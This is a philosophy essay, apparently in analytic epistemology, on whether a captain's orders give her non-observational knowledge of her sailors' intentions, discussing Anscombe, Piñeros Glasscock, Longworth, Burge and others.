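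Suppose a passenger wants to know whether the sailor means to clean the floor. If the captain says he does, and adds that the sailor has obeyed every order since Lisbon, the passenger can be more confident. The captain is like the mechanic in this respect, because evidence of past behavior supports what he says. If the sailor says he intends to clean it, and adds that he has noticed he usually does what the captain tells him, the passenger should start to wonder whether the sailor has made up his mind.

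The other difference Parrott identifies is that experts can share their standing, so two equally good mechanics deserve equal trust about an engine. But A. J. Ayer imagines a telepath who can report another person's beliefs and intentions as reliably as that person can, and Parrott agrees with him that we should not defer to the telepath as much as to the person. The same would be true of a devoted therapist who had reached that accuracy by ordinary means, and it seems to be true of the captain. If she tells the passenger that the sailor intends to clean the floor and the sailor sincerely denies it, it would be odd to treat them as two equal authorities who disagree.

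Parrott explains this by saying that each person alone has the authority to constitute her own attitudes, and that she expresses this authority when she says what they are. He does not claim that the two differences prove this explanation. According to Parrott, psychologists have found that close friends and family are often in as good a position to know someone's attitudes as that person is. He uses this finding to answer a critic who might say that nobody can share a person's standing because people are always better placed to know their own minds.

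A defender of the Texas argument could accept that we ought to believe the sailor over the captain and still insist that she knows his intention in the same way he does, because the deference Parrott describes does not depend on how well anyone knows the intention. But on the argument's first premise, people know their intentions by exercising their authority to constitute them. If the captain lacks that authority over the sailor's intention, she can't know it by exercising that authority.

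### Deferring to others about one's own mind

People sometimes take another person's word about what they themselves think or want. Longworth quotes Anthony Kenny's remark that a person's close friend or spouse may be better than he is at guessing the answer to a question such as "Do I really love her?" If a commander likewise knew a subordinate's mind and told him about it, obedience would be a familiar form of self-knowledge by testimony.

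Philosophers who have studied these cases find something unsatisfactory about them. Doyle (2019), in *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind*, argues that taking someone's word about one's own reason-responsive attitudes is second best. He models this claim on the view that there is something suboptimal about believing an act is wrong only because someone else says so. Doyle's explanation is that first-person knowledge involves both knowing that one is in a state of mind and finding that state intelligible from one's own point of view. Longworth similarly observes that a patient in psychoanalysis may learn a fact about herself from her analyst and be no better for it until she has integrated the knowledge into the rest of her mind.

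In *Aiding self-knowledge*, also from 2019, Doyle asks why an expert who knows something about a person's mind can't always just tell her. He answers that the expert's knowledge is sometimes "proleptic", meaning that it refers to an attitude the person would hold if she reflected in certain ways. Self-knowledge can't be proleptic, so in those cases she can't gain it simply by taking the expert's word. Suppose, to use my own example, that a counsellor knows his client wants to leave her job, in the sense that she would want to leave once she had thought about it honestly. She can't come to know that she wants to leave just by believing him, because she has to do that thinking first.

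A captain who has just given an order is in some ways like the counsellor. Her belief is about an intention the sailor will have if he responds as she expects, and until he responds, there is no intention for either of them to know about. But when she orders him to clean the floor, she isn't describing his mind, so he can't correct her as he could if she told him "You intend to clean the floor". The counsellor's client has to arrive at the attitude herself, whereas an obedient sailor can get his intention directly from what the captain says. Another person's word is therefore enough to give someone an intention in circumstances where it would not be enough to tell him what he already wants.

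The captain also depends on the sailor in a way that the argument for removing the asymmetry overlooks. Longworth suggests that other people's ability to know someone's mind may depend on that person's own reason working well, because they usually learn about him from what he says and does, which partly reflects what he knows about himself. The captain does not need to hear the sailor say anything, but she does need him to form a definite intention when he accepts an order. If a sailor salutes sincerely but, for reasons he hides from himself, will never pick up a mop, the captain may find his mind as hard to know as he does.

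In *Listening to algorithms* (2024), Doyle tries to explain why people feel uneasy about handing inquiry into their own minds to an AI. He compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, where a defendant may feel entitled to be treated as an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. He argues that agency-based accounts of first-person authority can justify that feeling. A sailor could similarly complain about a captain who was sure of him because nearly all sailors obey. It is less clear that he could complain if she was sure of him because he had just accepted the order, since she would not be treating him as a member of a class.

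### What the argument finds troubling about authority

The Texas paper also discusses the morality of practical authority. Philosophers have long thought that there is something morally problematic about such authority, usually on the grounds that commands interfere with people's responsiveness to their own reasons, which makes obedience look irrational or inconsistent with autonomy. The paper points out that this explanation assumes that exercising authority over someone means intentionally changing his reasons. Raz shares this assumption, and if he is right about what justifies authority, it is hard to see what anyone could object to in a captain whose orders always serve her sailors well.

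*Authority and self-knowledge* holds that this way of thinking misses the real problem. If a commander's order gives a sailor an intention, she has done what he was supposed to do for himself, and she has a kind of access to his mind that was supposed to be his alone. This worry would remain even if he were better off for every order he obeyed.

The paper's worry has to be about something that authority adds, because access to another person's mind is not troubling in itself. Longworth begins from the thought that people want others to know them, and friendship partly consists in such knowledge. There is also little wrong with a guest passing the salt because her neighbour asked for it, even if Roth and Story are right that she adopts her neighbour's intention. Parrott's account suggests that authority could cause subordinates a serious loss of standing. If a captain could constitute her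 sailors' intentions, we would have reason to believe her over them about what they intended, and a sailor who said "I'm not going to do it" would be mistaken about himself.

Authority does not normally remove the difference between self and other, because the subordinate can refuse. The worry that it does is most convincing where refusal has become hardest, as it might for a recruit whom months of drill have trained to move before he thinks. Such a recruit comes closest to the argument's picture of a person whose intentions someone else settles, and many people already find that kind of training disturbing. The worry is less convincing for an employee who follows her manager's instructions but would resign if they became unreasonable.

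A more modest worry is that authority makes subordinates' intentions less intelligible to them, even if their commanders never know those intentions in the way they do. The captain may want the floor clean because an inspector is coming aboard, and may not tell anyone. Each sailor then knows in the ordinary first-person way that he intends to clean the floor, but the only explanation he has for doing it tonight is that she told him to. On Doyle's view, part of the value of knowing one's own mind is finding it intelligible. People who spend their working lives carrying out unexplained orders have less of this than people who decide things for themselves.

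## Knowing what is done by ordering it

If a captain can know what her crew intend without observing them, her knowledge is most like an agent's knowledge of what he is bringing about. In section 45 of *Intention*, Anscombe discusses a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders. He cannot see the building and receives no reports. Anscombe holds that he knows what is done at the site, and she calls this practical knowledge.

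### What the director knows

Anscombe says that the director's imagination has to take the place of perception, and that it would have to be superhuman. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains that this is because the director has to know how far the work has got to know what to order next. He also has to settle everything in the right order, while someone who is only wondering how one might build a house can leave many points open. If the director talked about the roof, then some doors and then the foundations, he might be informative, but nobody could build a house by following him.

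According to Anscombe, the first thing the director knows is what the house is like, which a passer-by could find out by looking. In *Authoritative Knowledge*, Piñeros Glasscock points out that this includes facts that are not actions, such as the number of bathrooms. He thinks it still counts as practical knowledge because it causes what is known, in two senses. The director's orders lead the workers to build the house, and they set the standard for judging it. If he ordered three windows and the house has two, the mistake is in the house. Piñeros Glasscock accepts that the dependence is weaker here than in some of a person's own actions. Whether a hand movement is a greeting depends on whether the person means it as one, but whether a wall is white does not depend on what the director thinks.

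One might object that the director can say only that the house is as he ordered if the workers have obeyed him. In reply, Anscombe describes writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and asks whether she should have said "this is what I am writing, if my intention is getting executed" or simply "this is what I am writing". Özaltun thinks that a director who knew only the conditional would be no better off than someone whose daydream about a house happened to match a real one. But the director's orders are the reason the house is as it is, so the match is not a coincidence. However, chalk can break but cannot refuse to write, so the blackboard example fits workers who bungle an order better than workers who reject it.

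Özaltun also holds that the agent in this example is the director, not the workmen who carry the doors and pillars, because the director decides what to do next. This shows why Anscombe would use him to explain an agent's knowledge, but it makes the example less useful for finding out what a commander knows about other minds. The workmen do what the director's own hands would otherwise do. He could know that the house has a chimney without knowing what any bricklayer intends, since a bricklayer who thought he was building a bakery might lay the same bricks.

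### Why an order is not a piece of knowledge

Near the beginning of *Intention*, Anscombe defines prediction broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. As Hubbs reports, she describes a command as "a description of a future action, addressed to the prospective agent", in a form meant to make that person do it. People usually give orders with some intention, but she denies that an order, as such, expresses a volition. The order "Clean the floor" describes a future action, but it does not become false if nobody cleans the floor.

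Later in the book, Anscombe uses the example of a soldier with false teeth. When an army doctor orders him to clench his teeth, he takes them out, hands them over and tells the doctor to clench them, for which he faces a court martial. Anscombe says that "Do not clench your teeth" contradicts the order, but the fact that his teeth are false does not, even though someone who knew this could have predicted that he would not clench them. She makes a parallel claim about the man pumping water into a house. Someone who says "Oh, no, you aren't" and goes to make a hole in the pipe with a pickaxe contradicts the man's description of what he is doing. Telling him that the pipe already has a hole in it does not contradict his description in the way that interests her.

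Anscombe does not think this comparison is enough. If it were, a report that the director's workers were on strike would no more contradict his account of the house than the missing teeth contradict the doctor. In the book's table of contents, she calls the comparison an attempted solution and adds "Inadequacy of this solution". Her reason is that an agent's description of what he is doing is a piece of knowledge, but "an order is not a piece of knowledge".

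The doctor was not claiming that the soldier would clench his teeth, so the missing teeth cannot show that the order was false. If the doctor also believed that the soldier would clench them, the missing teeth made that belief false. Similarly, a captain's order can stand whatever her sailors do, but a refusal can falsify her belief about what they will do. If she knows anything about them through giving the order, it is because of a belief like this that goes with it.

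### When the workers do nothing

In her table of contents, Anscombe also asks how the director can have knowledge if his orders are not carried out. She answers with the remark she borrows from Theophrastus, that the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment. Hubbs takes this to mean that the director takes the first step in building the house by ordering it, so something is already happening for him to know about, and whether the workers finish the house is a matter of performance.

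Özaltun denies that the director still knows anything about the house when nobody obeys him. She reads the passage as a dialogue in which an imaginary opponent assumes that the director's knowledge would survive, and Anscombe ridicules this as a "funny sort of knowledge". On this reading, the remark about performance explains how the director came to lack knowledge. He misread no evidence and was wrong only because the workers did not do what he had ordered. Schwenkler's *Non-Observational Knowledge of Action* (2012) reports that the stronger claim, that the knowledge survives, has won few supporters, since "practical" knowledge that one is doing something one isn't doing hardly seems to be knowledge. Özaltun's position is more defensible, whether or not Anscombe held it. Because the mistake is in the performance, the director has good reason to send the workers back instead of redrawing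 the plans, but this does not show that he knew anything about a house nobody was building.

The other reply to the strike is that practical knowledge is about what is under way. Hubbs takes this from Michael Thompson and illustrates it with the man at the pump. Suppose the pipe is sound and the water is on its way when a hydrogen bomb destroys everything. The man never replenished the supply, but he was replenishing it, and he knew that he was. Adrian Haddock adds that someone whose chalk has run out is still writing a sentence while he picks up another piece. Kirley's *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* describes a recent defence of Anscombe along these lines, which answers Donald Davidson's example of a man who makes ten legible carbon copies at once, intentionally but without believing that he will succeed. On this defence, the knowledge an agent needs is a judgement about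 what he is doing, and Davidson's example does not count against that.

How much this allows depends on how the action is described. Schwenkler says someone can be walking to a building even when he is heading in the wrong direction, but he is walking towards it only if he is getting closer. Likewise, a crew can be cleaning the floor while still filling buckets, but a crew on strike is not cleaning it in any sense. Thompson also says we have practical knowledge of a thing only while it is unfinished. If he is right, the reply does not cover a captain's belief that the floor will be clean tomorrow, or the director's knowledge of the completed house.

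It is even less helpful for knowledge of intentions. Cleaning a floor takes time, so a sailor can be cleaning it before he has cleaned it. Intending to clean it is not a process like this, and a sailor who is still deciding whether to obey an order does not yet intend to obey it. As soon as the captain has spoken, only her own attempt to get the floor cleaned is certainly under way.

### Authority as a source of knowledge

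Piñeros Glasscock offers an account of how a belief that accompanies an order could be knowledge. He starts from a tradition, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, which holds that certain basic sources give people direct knowledge of the world. These include perception, memory, testimony, reasoning and reflection. Each can go wrong, but using one is enough for knowledge when conditions are right. He argues that authority is another such source.

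Piñeros Glasscock understands authority broadly, as the power to settle a matter by some conventionally recognised means. Besides captains, his examples include the child in *The Little Prince* who says that his drawing shows a boa constrictor eating an elephant, although adults take it for a hat. Another is a father whose wife has died in childbirth and who tells a nurse that the baby's name is Juliana. Piñeros Glasscock thinks these people have knowledge because they can properly assert what they believe, and others can learn it from them. If a passenger asks whether the floors are clean, the captain can tell him that they are, and the passenger then knows it too.

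The warrant for direct knowledge comes from something other than an inference, such as an experience or a skill. Knowledge is inferential only if the knower uses suitable premises, rather than merely having them. If the baker with the kitchen timer had believed on a whim that thirty minutes had passed, she would not have known it, even if she had beliefs from which she could have inferred it. A belief can also lead to knowledge without being a premise for it. The baker may hear the timer only because she knew she had to stay near the kitchen, but that knowledge is not part of her grounds for thinking the timer is ringing.

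The rival view is modelled on Sarah Paul's account, on which people infer what they are doing from what they intend. Paul thinks that they also draw on knowledge of their abilities, their record of doing what they intend, and their circumstances. As Schwenkler quotes her, the last of these may amount to having no reason to expect an obstruction. Piñeros Glasscock constructs a similar inference for commanders:

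1. I order that *p*.
2. What I order generally happens.
3. So *p*.

He mentions two reasons for doubting that captains reason in this way, and thinks Paul can answer both. The first is that captains do not notice themselves doing it, but people make many inferences without noticing. The second is that the captain may seem to have too little evidence, because nothing that was true before she spoke would have shown that the crew would clean the cabin. But her order is new evidence, and she knows about it as soon as she gives it. Since the inferential account explains her knowledge without positing another source of knowledge, he accepts that the burden is on him to show that it is wrong.

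He also argues, in *Alienation or Regress* (2020), that Paul's view of people's own actions leads either to an alienated relation to those actions or to a vicious regress. The alienation objection would be weak against the captain's inference. It may be odd for someone to work out what she herself is doing from premises about how she usually behaves, but it isn't odd for her to work out what other people will do that way. Arguing against the inferential account of commanders therefore requires separate objections, and Piñeros Glasscock has two.

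### Chatty Charlie

His first argument is about Chatty Charlie, a man who says aloud everything he thinks. In a shop, he announces that the floor is white, that the tomato feels soft and that he still needs eggs. Piñeros Glasscock puts him in the place of the father at the hospital. When the nurse asks for the baby's name, Charlie says that they never settled it, asks himself what he should call her, and replies that her name is Juliana. The argument can be set out as follows:

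1. Charlie's reply is a correct assertion.
2. People can correctly assert only what they know.
3. So Charlie knows that the baby's name is Juliana.
4. If he knew this by inference, he would have used the premises that he was exercising his authority to name her and that her name would therefore be Juliana.
5. Charlie says everything he thinks, and he did not say these things.
6. So he did not know it by inference.

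An opponent could say that Charlie believes these premises without voicing them, because beliefs are dispositions. Piñeros Glasscock answers that a belief has to be active to serve as a premise. An opponent could also say that Charlie is making a decision rather than an assertion. Piñeros Glasscock answers that Charlie is informing the nurse, who can pass the name on. It would also be absurd for Charlie to add that he doesn't know whether that is her name.

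The second premise is disputed, as Piñeros Glasscock acknowledges. A larger limitation is that Charlie has no unconscious thoughts, while Paul's claim is about people who do. The example could therefore show that someone might know a thing through authority without inferring it, even if ordinary captains always infer it. That would still be an interesting result, since it would mean the inference is not essential.

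Naming a baby is also an unusually easy case, because a father does most of what it takes to name his daughter by saying what her name is. Piñeros Glasscock extends the argument to a captain who assigns posts by saying things like "Sailor C will be in the top deck". He thinks these assertions are clearly correct even if the captain has not inferred that the sailors will obey. However, saying this to Sailor C is a way of giving him an order, so it may sound correct only because the captain is entitled to order it. A better example is a passenger asking the captain where Sailor C will be tomorrow. The captain can reply that he will be on the top deck. If the passenger asks how she knows, "I put him there" is a good answer on a well-run ship, but a poor one if the crew has started to ignore their postings.

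If the captain immediately added that Sailor C intends to go there, it would sound premature, and the passenger might wonder whether the sailor had said anything. This may sound odd partly because people rarely talk about the intentions of someone they expect to obey. Even so, the argument is most convincing about the baby's name, less convincing about where the sailor will be, and least convincing about what he intends.

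### Naming a line in a proof

Piñeros Glasscock's second argument adapts a debate about memory. Roderick Chisholm argued that anyone who follows a long proof has to remember the earlier steps, and so relies on the premise that what she seems to remember is true. Her grounds for that premise are partly empirical, so he concluded that she does not know the result a priori (independently of experience). Tyler Burge argued in the other direction that people clearly do know the results of some long proofs a priori, so they must be able to rely on remembered steps without any premise about memory.

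In the parallel argument, someone wants the area of a triangle with a base of 6 cm and two other sides of 5 cm each. She draws a line from the top corner to the middle of the base and says "Let this line be *db*". By Pythagoras's theorem, *db*² = 5² − 3² = 16, so *db* is 4 cm long and the area is 6 × 4 ÷ 2 = 12 cm². She settles what "*db*" refers to by naming the line, which Piñeros Glasscock considers a small exercise of authority. If authority gave only inferential knowledge, her proof would need the premise that a line she decides to call *db* has that name. Her justification would then rest partly on her experience of how reliable her own decisions are. But a proof about a triangle should contain only mathematics, so he concludes that she knows the line's name directly.

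Piñeros Glasscock extends this conclusion to authority in general. To the objection that naming a line is special because it cannot fail, he replies that exercises of authority over names can fail too. If the father dies of a stroke as soon as he has named his daughter, and the nurse mishears him and writes "Juana" on the birth certificate, his belief about her name is false. Piñeros Glasscock adds that demanding sources of knowledge that never fail would lead to scepticism about knowledge generally.

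He is right not to demand infallibility, but the proof and the ship differ in other ways. The argument about the proof works because adding a premise about the person's decisions would turn a priori knowledge into empirical knowledge. No one thinks the captain knows a priori that the floor will be clean, so a premise about her crew would not cause this problem. Also, once someone has named the line, the proof can continue without anyone else doing anything, whereas the floor will stay dirty unless a sailor decides to clean it or lets the captain decide for him. The proof therefore makes it plausible that authority sometimes gives direct knowledge, but it doesn't show that a captain has such knowledge about her crew.

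### What would make the captain's belief reliable

Piñeros Glasscock also proposes an account of where the captain's warrant comes from, if not from inference. He models it on perception, which he thinks gives knowledge when it meets two conditions. The first is an informational link between the person and the world. When a baker hears her timer, her experience is accurate only if a timer is ringing, and it changes when the sound does. The second is a skill that makes the resulting beliefs reliably true. If the baker could not tell the timer from a whistling teapot, she would be right only by luck.

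With authority, the link runs in the opposite direction. The crew change the cabin to match the captain's order. If they have trouble with one way of cleaning the floor, they try another. Orders can go unfulfilled, much as people can imagine things that don't exist. But Piñeros Glasscock thinks an unfulfilled order is abnormal and calls for an explanation, while imagining something unreal is normal. He therefore thinks the match between the order and the floor is not an accident.

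The captain's belief is reliable mostly because of the sailors' skills. He compares this with a patient who learns from her doctor that a scan shows a tumour she could not have recognised herself. Authority is likewise a system of reliance. Subordinates rely on the commander to make good decisions, and she relies on them to carry the decisions out, which lets her take credit for their skills. If her sailors don't know how to clean, she can't know directly that the floor will be clean, even if it turns out to be.

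A playground bully is a test case for this account. He tells another child, "You will give me your lunch right now", and the child does. The child makes what he said true, and the demand may work every time. Piñeros Glasscock denies that the bully has direct knowledge, because there is no system of reliance under which he gets credit for what the child does. The bully can know only by inference that he will get the lunch. Piñeros Glasscock says he is hesitant about this, and suggests that the bully may have a kind of illegitimate authority after all.

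His hesitation is reasonable. If the child has handed over his lunch every day for a year, the bully may expect it as unthinkingly as the captain expects a clean floor, and he may be right just as often. It is hard to see why deserving less credit should prevent him from knowing directly. Many real commanders also somewhat resemble the bully. A sailor forced into the navy may obey a lawful captain only because he fears the lash. If a system of reliance requires willing cooperation, the captain doesn't directly know what that sailor will do. If it requires only a settled arrangement, a year of bullying might be enough.

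Piñeros Glasscock suggests that a captain seems to need beliefs about her crew's obedience and competence only because she needs certain skills, such as giving only orders that are likely to succeed, enforcing discipline and choosing the right sailors for each task. But to give only orders that are likely to succeed, she has to consider beforehand whether the crew would carry them out. So when she orders them to clean the floor, she already believes that they will if ordered to. She then needs very little further reasoning to conclude that they will clean it, and it would be strange if she did so without relying on that belief.

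The account also makes a commander's knowledge depend on facts that she may not notice. Piñeros Glasscock discusses the naming of John the Baptist in Luke's Gospel. His mother, Elizabeth, says that he will be called John, but her neighbours do not accept the name until his father, Zacharias, writes it down. On Piñeros Glasscock's view, only Zacharias's authority gives direct knowledge, because the neighbours recognise only his. A new captain might likewise not realise that her crew still take orders only from the first mate. She could be as confident as other captains and still lack the knowledge that they have through giving orders.

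### From the floor to the sailor's intention

It might at first seem easier for a captain to know what a sailor intends than to know that the floor will be clean. Her order normally leads him to form an intention, and the intention leads him to clean the floor. If there is an informational link between her and the floor, it passes through his mind, so fewer things can go wrong between her and his mind than between her and the floor. Even if he cleans badly, he may still intend to do what she says. For her to know his intention, he would need to be good at understanding and accepting orders, but he would not need to be good at cleaning.

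But on Anscombe's definition, an order describes a future action, not an intention. If the captain orders a sailor to clean the floor and then believes that he intends to clean it, her belief goes beyond the content of her order. She may have inferred his intention from the further belief that people who do what they are told usually mean to do it. Her belief about his intention would then be more like the baker's belief that thirty minutes have passed, which the baker infers, than the baker's belief that the timer is ringing.

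A defender of direct knowledge could reply that the captain doesn't need that further belief as a premise. If Hubbs is right, accepting an order requires forming an intention to carry it out, and anyone who understands orders knows this, at least roughly. The captain's understanding of orders could remain in the background, like the baker's knowledge of what a timer is. This is a good reply, but it applies only if the sailor has accepted the order and the captain knows that he has.

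Schwenkler describes an imaginary "action-reader" who can tell without looking what anyone is doing as soon as they start. He argues that her knowledge would still differ from the knowledge people have of their own actions, because she would only have unusual access to what happens. If she could read intentions too, she would notice when a sailor silently refused an order, whereas the captain would not. Unlike the action-reader, though, the captain influences what the sailor intends. That makes the captain's knowledge more like an agent's, but usually causing an intention is not the same as detecting whether the sailor has formed it this time.

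### Two hundred orders

An invented example helps show how much reliability can establish. Suppose a captain gives 200 orders during a voyage. Her sailors refuse 4, accept but bungle 6, and carry out the other 190. After each order, she believes that the sailor intends to carry it out and that he will succeed. Assume that sailors who accept an order always intend to carry it out, and that those who refuse never do the work by accident.

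| What the sailor does | Orders | Her belief about his intention | Her belief about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 4 | False | False |
| Accepts but bungles | 6 | True | False |
| Carries out the order | 190 | True | True |

She is right about intentions in 196 cases out of 200, or 98%, and right about outcomes in 190, or 95%. If she later finds that a job has not been done, the sailor more likely than not meant to do it, since this was true in 6 of the 10 failures.

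Someone who knew these figures could reasonably infer that the sailor intends to carry out the order, since sailors nearly always accept this captain's orders and she has just given one. But the figures would also support the claim that her beliefs come from a reliable source and need no inference, so we can't use them to decide between the two accounts.

Being right 98% of the time is also not enough for knowledge. In a lottery with 200 tickets and 4 prizes, someone who believes that her ticket will lose has the same chance of being right, but it would be odd to say before the draw that she knows it will lose. Piñeros Glasscock concludes from lotteries that a person doesn't know something if she regards its being false as a live possibility. He applies this to William James's example of a climber who is more likely to survive a leap if he believes that he will. Some philosophers think such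 a belief can't be knowledge because it is a kind of wishful thinking. Piñeros Glasscock argues that the climber lacks knowledge if he has doubts, or if thinking about failure could easily make him fall, but that a skilled and confident climber knows he will make it. By this standard, a captain who wonders whether her latest order will also be refused does not know what the sailor intends, whether or not she makes an inference.

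A captain who has no such doubts is better placed than the owner of the lottery ticket, because a sailor's refusal of a normal order usually needs explaining, while one ticket winning and another losing does not. This is a reason to think that 98% could be enough for knowledge on the ship. It does not show that the knowledge is direct, because someone who infers what the sailor intends can also rely on the fact that sailors normally accept orders.

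It also matters who refused. Suppose one sailor received 20 of the 200 orders and made all 4 refusals. The captain is then right about his intentions 80% of the time and about everyone else's every time. If she forms the same belief about him as about the others, her overall record overstates how reliable she is about him. She can correct this by becoming more cautious about him, and Piñeros Glasscock could describe this caution as part of her skill in choosing sailors. But this skill depends on how the sailors have acted in the past, and the more her success relies on it, the less her success comes from simply giving orders.

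The direct account does better with a commander who has never thought about any record of obedience. Imagine a very young queen who tells a footman to bring her cake and has never wondered whether footmen do as they are told. Hers always do. She seems to know that the cake is coming, even though she has no belief about how often her orders succeed. Young children similarly seem to learn things from adults without first concluding that adults are truthful. It is less clear that the queen knows what the footman intends. She may think only about the cake, and once she starts to think of him as having his own intentions, she is able to see that he could refuse.

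The captain who gave the 200 orders has known this about her sailors for a long time. She is right more often about what they intend than about what they achieve, but the case that she knows their intentions directly is weaker. She also held the same belief, in the same way, about the sailors who refused.

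## Taking the subordinate's word, and acting together

Taking a sailor's word is an ordinary way for a captain to learn what he intends, but some philosophers think that she can then know it without observation, and on the same basis as he does. If so, the sailor's "Aye, captain" might explain knowledge that she otherwise seems to get from giving the order. Alternatively, the captain and her crew may be acting together, and people who do so may know without observation what they are all doing.

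### Taking someone's word

Longworth (2019), in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, takes an example from Anscombe. In front of a nurse, a doctor tells a patient, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre". The remark can at once express the doctor's intention, give the nurse an order and inform the patient. Anscombe denies that the patient normally infers what will happen from the fact that the doctor said it. The patient would just say that the doctor told him. He knows that the doctor spoke because he heard it, so anything he inferred from that would rest on observation. If he doesn't infer what will happen, that reason for calling his knowledge observational no longer applies.

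In this example, the doctor tells the patient what the nurse will do, but nobody, including the nurse, has told the doctor. The example therefore explains how a passenger could learn from the captain what her sailors will do. For the captain to learn about a sailor this way, the sailor would have to tell her.

Suppose the sailor says over the speaker, "I'm cleaning the floor". He knows this without observation, and Longworth asks whether the captain can too, by accepting what he says. In Marshall's interview with him, *Cashing the Cheques of Common Sense*, Longworth defends "preservationism", the view that a hearer can come to have the speaker's own reasons. He thinks knowing something requires conclusive reasons for believing it. The sailor's general honesty would not give the captain conclusive reasons, since honest people sometimes get things wrong. But the sailor has conclusive reasons,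 and the captain might acquire them by believing him. One might object that she can't have his reasons until she believes him, so they can't be her reasons for believing him. Longworth replies that they can still support her belief once she has it.

### Burge on understanding speech

Tyler Burge, whose argument about remembering long proofs Piñeros Glasscock adapted, also developed a theory of what entitles people to believe what they hear. His Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled a priori to accept something that is presented as true and that she finds intelligible, unless she has stronger reasons not to. For the captain, the argument goes as follows:

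1. She seems to understand the sailor's statement, which entitles her to suppose that it comes from a rational source.
2. A rational source entitles her to suppose that the statement is true.
3. If she did understand him and he was expressing knowledge, the warrant for his belief also supports hers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that Burge later used this work to rethink the problem of other minds. In 1998, he disputed the usual view that people know their own minds immediately but know other minds by observation and inference. He argued that understanding speech can give a person knowledge of another mind without inference, and that the warrant for this knowledge is intellectual, not perceptual. It would still differ from self-knowledge, because she would know the other person's thoughts in contrast to thoughts she knows as her own.

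One objection is that the captain has to hear the sailor. Burge at first replied that hearing only makes her understanding possible and adds nothing to her warrant, much as memory lets a person follow a proof without being one of its premises. A crackling speaker could still leave the captain with no warrant for believing the sailor, even if her hearing adds nothing to her warrant when the line is clear.

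Burge later withdrew this reply. Longworth thinks he was right to, because hearing someone's speech is plausibly part of understanding it. Even if hearing only made understanding possible, the captain would still know, through understanding, that this sailor said this thing just now, and it is hard to see how she could know that except by perception. So if her understanding is part of what warrants her belief, her warrant is partly observational.

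### Longworth's version

Longworth accepts that understanding speech is observational, but he proposes that it need not be part of the hearer's warrant. He distinguishes the captain's own warrant for accepting what she hears from the sailor's warrant for what he says. Her own warrant puts her in a position to draw on his, and her belief about what he is doing then rests on his alone. As his is non-observational, so is hers. The proposal requires several things to be true:

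- the sailor knows without observation what he is doing or intends to do, and his words express this knowledge;
- the captain understands him and has no stronger reason to doubt him;
- she accepts what he says, and does not infer it from the fact that he said it;
- his warrant is enough by itself to make her belief knowledge.

The last condition looks easy to meet, since the subordinate's warrant was enough to give him knowledge. But Longworth considers the possibility that only part of that warrant passes to the commander, and that her general entitlement to accept things has to supply the rest. He replies that this entitlement does not come from hearing anything, so her understanding of the subordinate's words could still only make her knowledge possible. He admits that the proposal needs more work and describes its prospects as "not outrageously bleak".

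When the captain watches the sailor mopping on a camera, her warrant comes from what she sees, but when she believes what he tells her, she can take over what he already knows without observation. This difference makes it reasonable to call hearing him an enabling condition without applying the term to the camera picture, or to anything else that is inconvenient. It doesn't prove that hearing contributes nothing.

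Even if Longworth is right, the captain needed a sign from the sailor to learn his intention, because she would know nothing if he had kept quiet. But her belief would rest on his own grounds, which brings her closer to knowing his mind as he knows it than the order could. Her authority plays no part in this, since a passenger beside her who believes the sailor gets the same knowledge, and both of them depend on the sailor's having known first.

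### What "Aye, captain" tells the captain

The sailor's reply is usually shorter than "I'm cleaning the floor". "Aye" might mean only that he has heard the order, which is half of uptake. It might report an intention he formed while the captain was speaking, or he might make up his mind by saying it. Only in the last two cases could the captain learn his intention by taking his word. Crews often repeat orders back so that the captain can catch mistakes. If she said "cabin" and the sailor answers "Clean the galley, aye", she can tell that he misheard.

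Suppose the captain orders three sailors to clean a cabin each. Ames says "Aye, captain" and means it. Birk says "Aye, captain" but plans to go to sleep instead. Cole says nothing but intends to do as he was told. The captain believes that all three intend to carry out the order.

If Longworth is right, the commander can know what Ames intends by accepting his word. Birk can't pass on knowledge of an intention he doesn't have, so her belief about him is false. But his lie does not show that she fails to know what Ames intends, just as the possibility of mutiny does not rule out knowledge of an obedient crew.

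Cole is the most useful of the three cases for testing what the order does, because the commander has no word from him to accept. On a well-run ship, she may still seem to know that he will clean his cabin, but that depends largely on what silence normally means there. If her sailors usually answer, Cole's silence gives her some reason to think that he did not hear her or is refusing. If they usually answer only when there is a problem, his silence is a kind of reply, and she relies on a custom to understand it. Unless she can properly ignore his silence, Cole's case does not support the view that the order itself gives her knowledge.

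Authority can also make an acknowledgement weaker evidence of what the subordinate intends. A friend who doesn't want to help someone move house can usually say so, but a sailor who says "No, captain" might lose his shore leave, so he has a reason to say "Aye" whatever he intends. Burge's principle entitles the captain to accept what she hears unless she has stronger reasons not to, and knowing that nobody dares to refuse her could be such a reason.

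The captain whose sailors refused 4 of her 200 orders was right about their intentions 98% of the time. Suppose that everyone who accepts an order says "Aye". If all four refusals are open, an "Aye" is always sincere, so hearing one raises the chance that the sailor intends to obey from 98% to 100%. If two of the four sailors who refuse say "Aye" to avoid trouble, she hears it 198 times and it is sincere 196 times, or about 99%. If all four say it, she hears it after every order and it is sincere 98% of the time, which is no better than what she could expect without listening. So the more her crew fear her, the less she can learn from their replies about what they intend.

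But an acknowledgement may do more than give evidence. Eilan, in *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe*, rejects the assumption that knowledge of other minds always rests on observation. Her main question is how people know that others exist at all, and she answers that this knowledge comes from conversations in which people address each other as "you". When a friend in such a conversation says "I'm sad", the hearer immediately learns something she could express as "You are sad". Eilan thinks such address has to be mutual. For example, a person may fail to catch a friend's eye across a room because the friend is daydreaming.

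If the same is true of orders, the captain is only trying to address Cole until he responds, whereas Ames's "Aye" puts him and the captain in touch. Giving an order does not seem to require a response, since an order on a noticeboard can bind sailors who never answer it. But Eilan's account explains why a captain who hears nothing may feel that she has been talking to a loudspeaker, even if she is confident the crew will obey.

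### Knowing what "we" are doing

The second explanation begins with things that people do together. Several people can surround a mayor although none of them surrounds him alone. If a person who does something intentionally knows without observation what she is doing, perhaps the people surrounding the mayor know together, without observation, what they are doing. Longworth sets out how this might lead to knowledge of one another:

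1. The participants know without observation what they are doing together.
2. So each participant knows without observation what they are doing together.
3. So each participant knows without observation what each of the others is doing.

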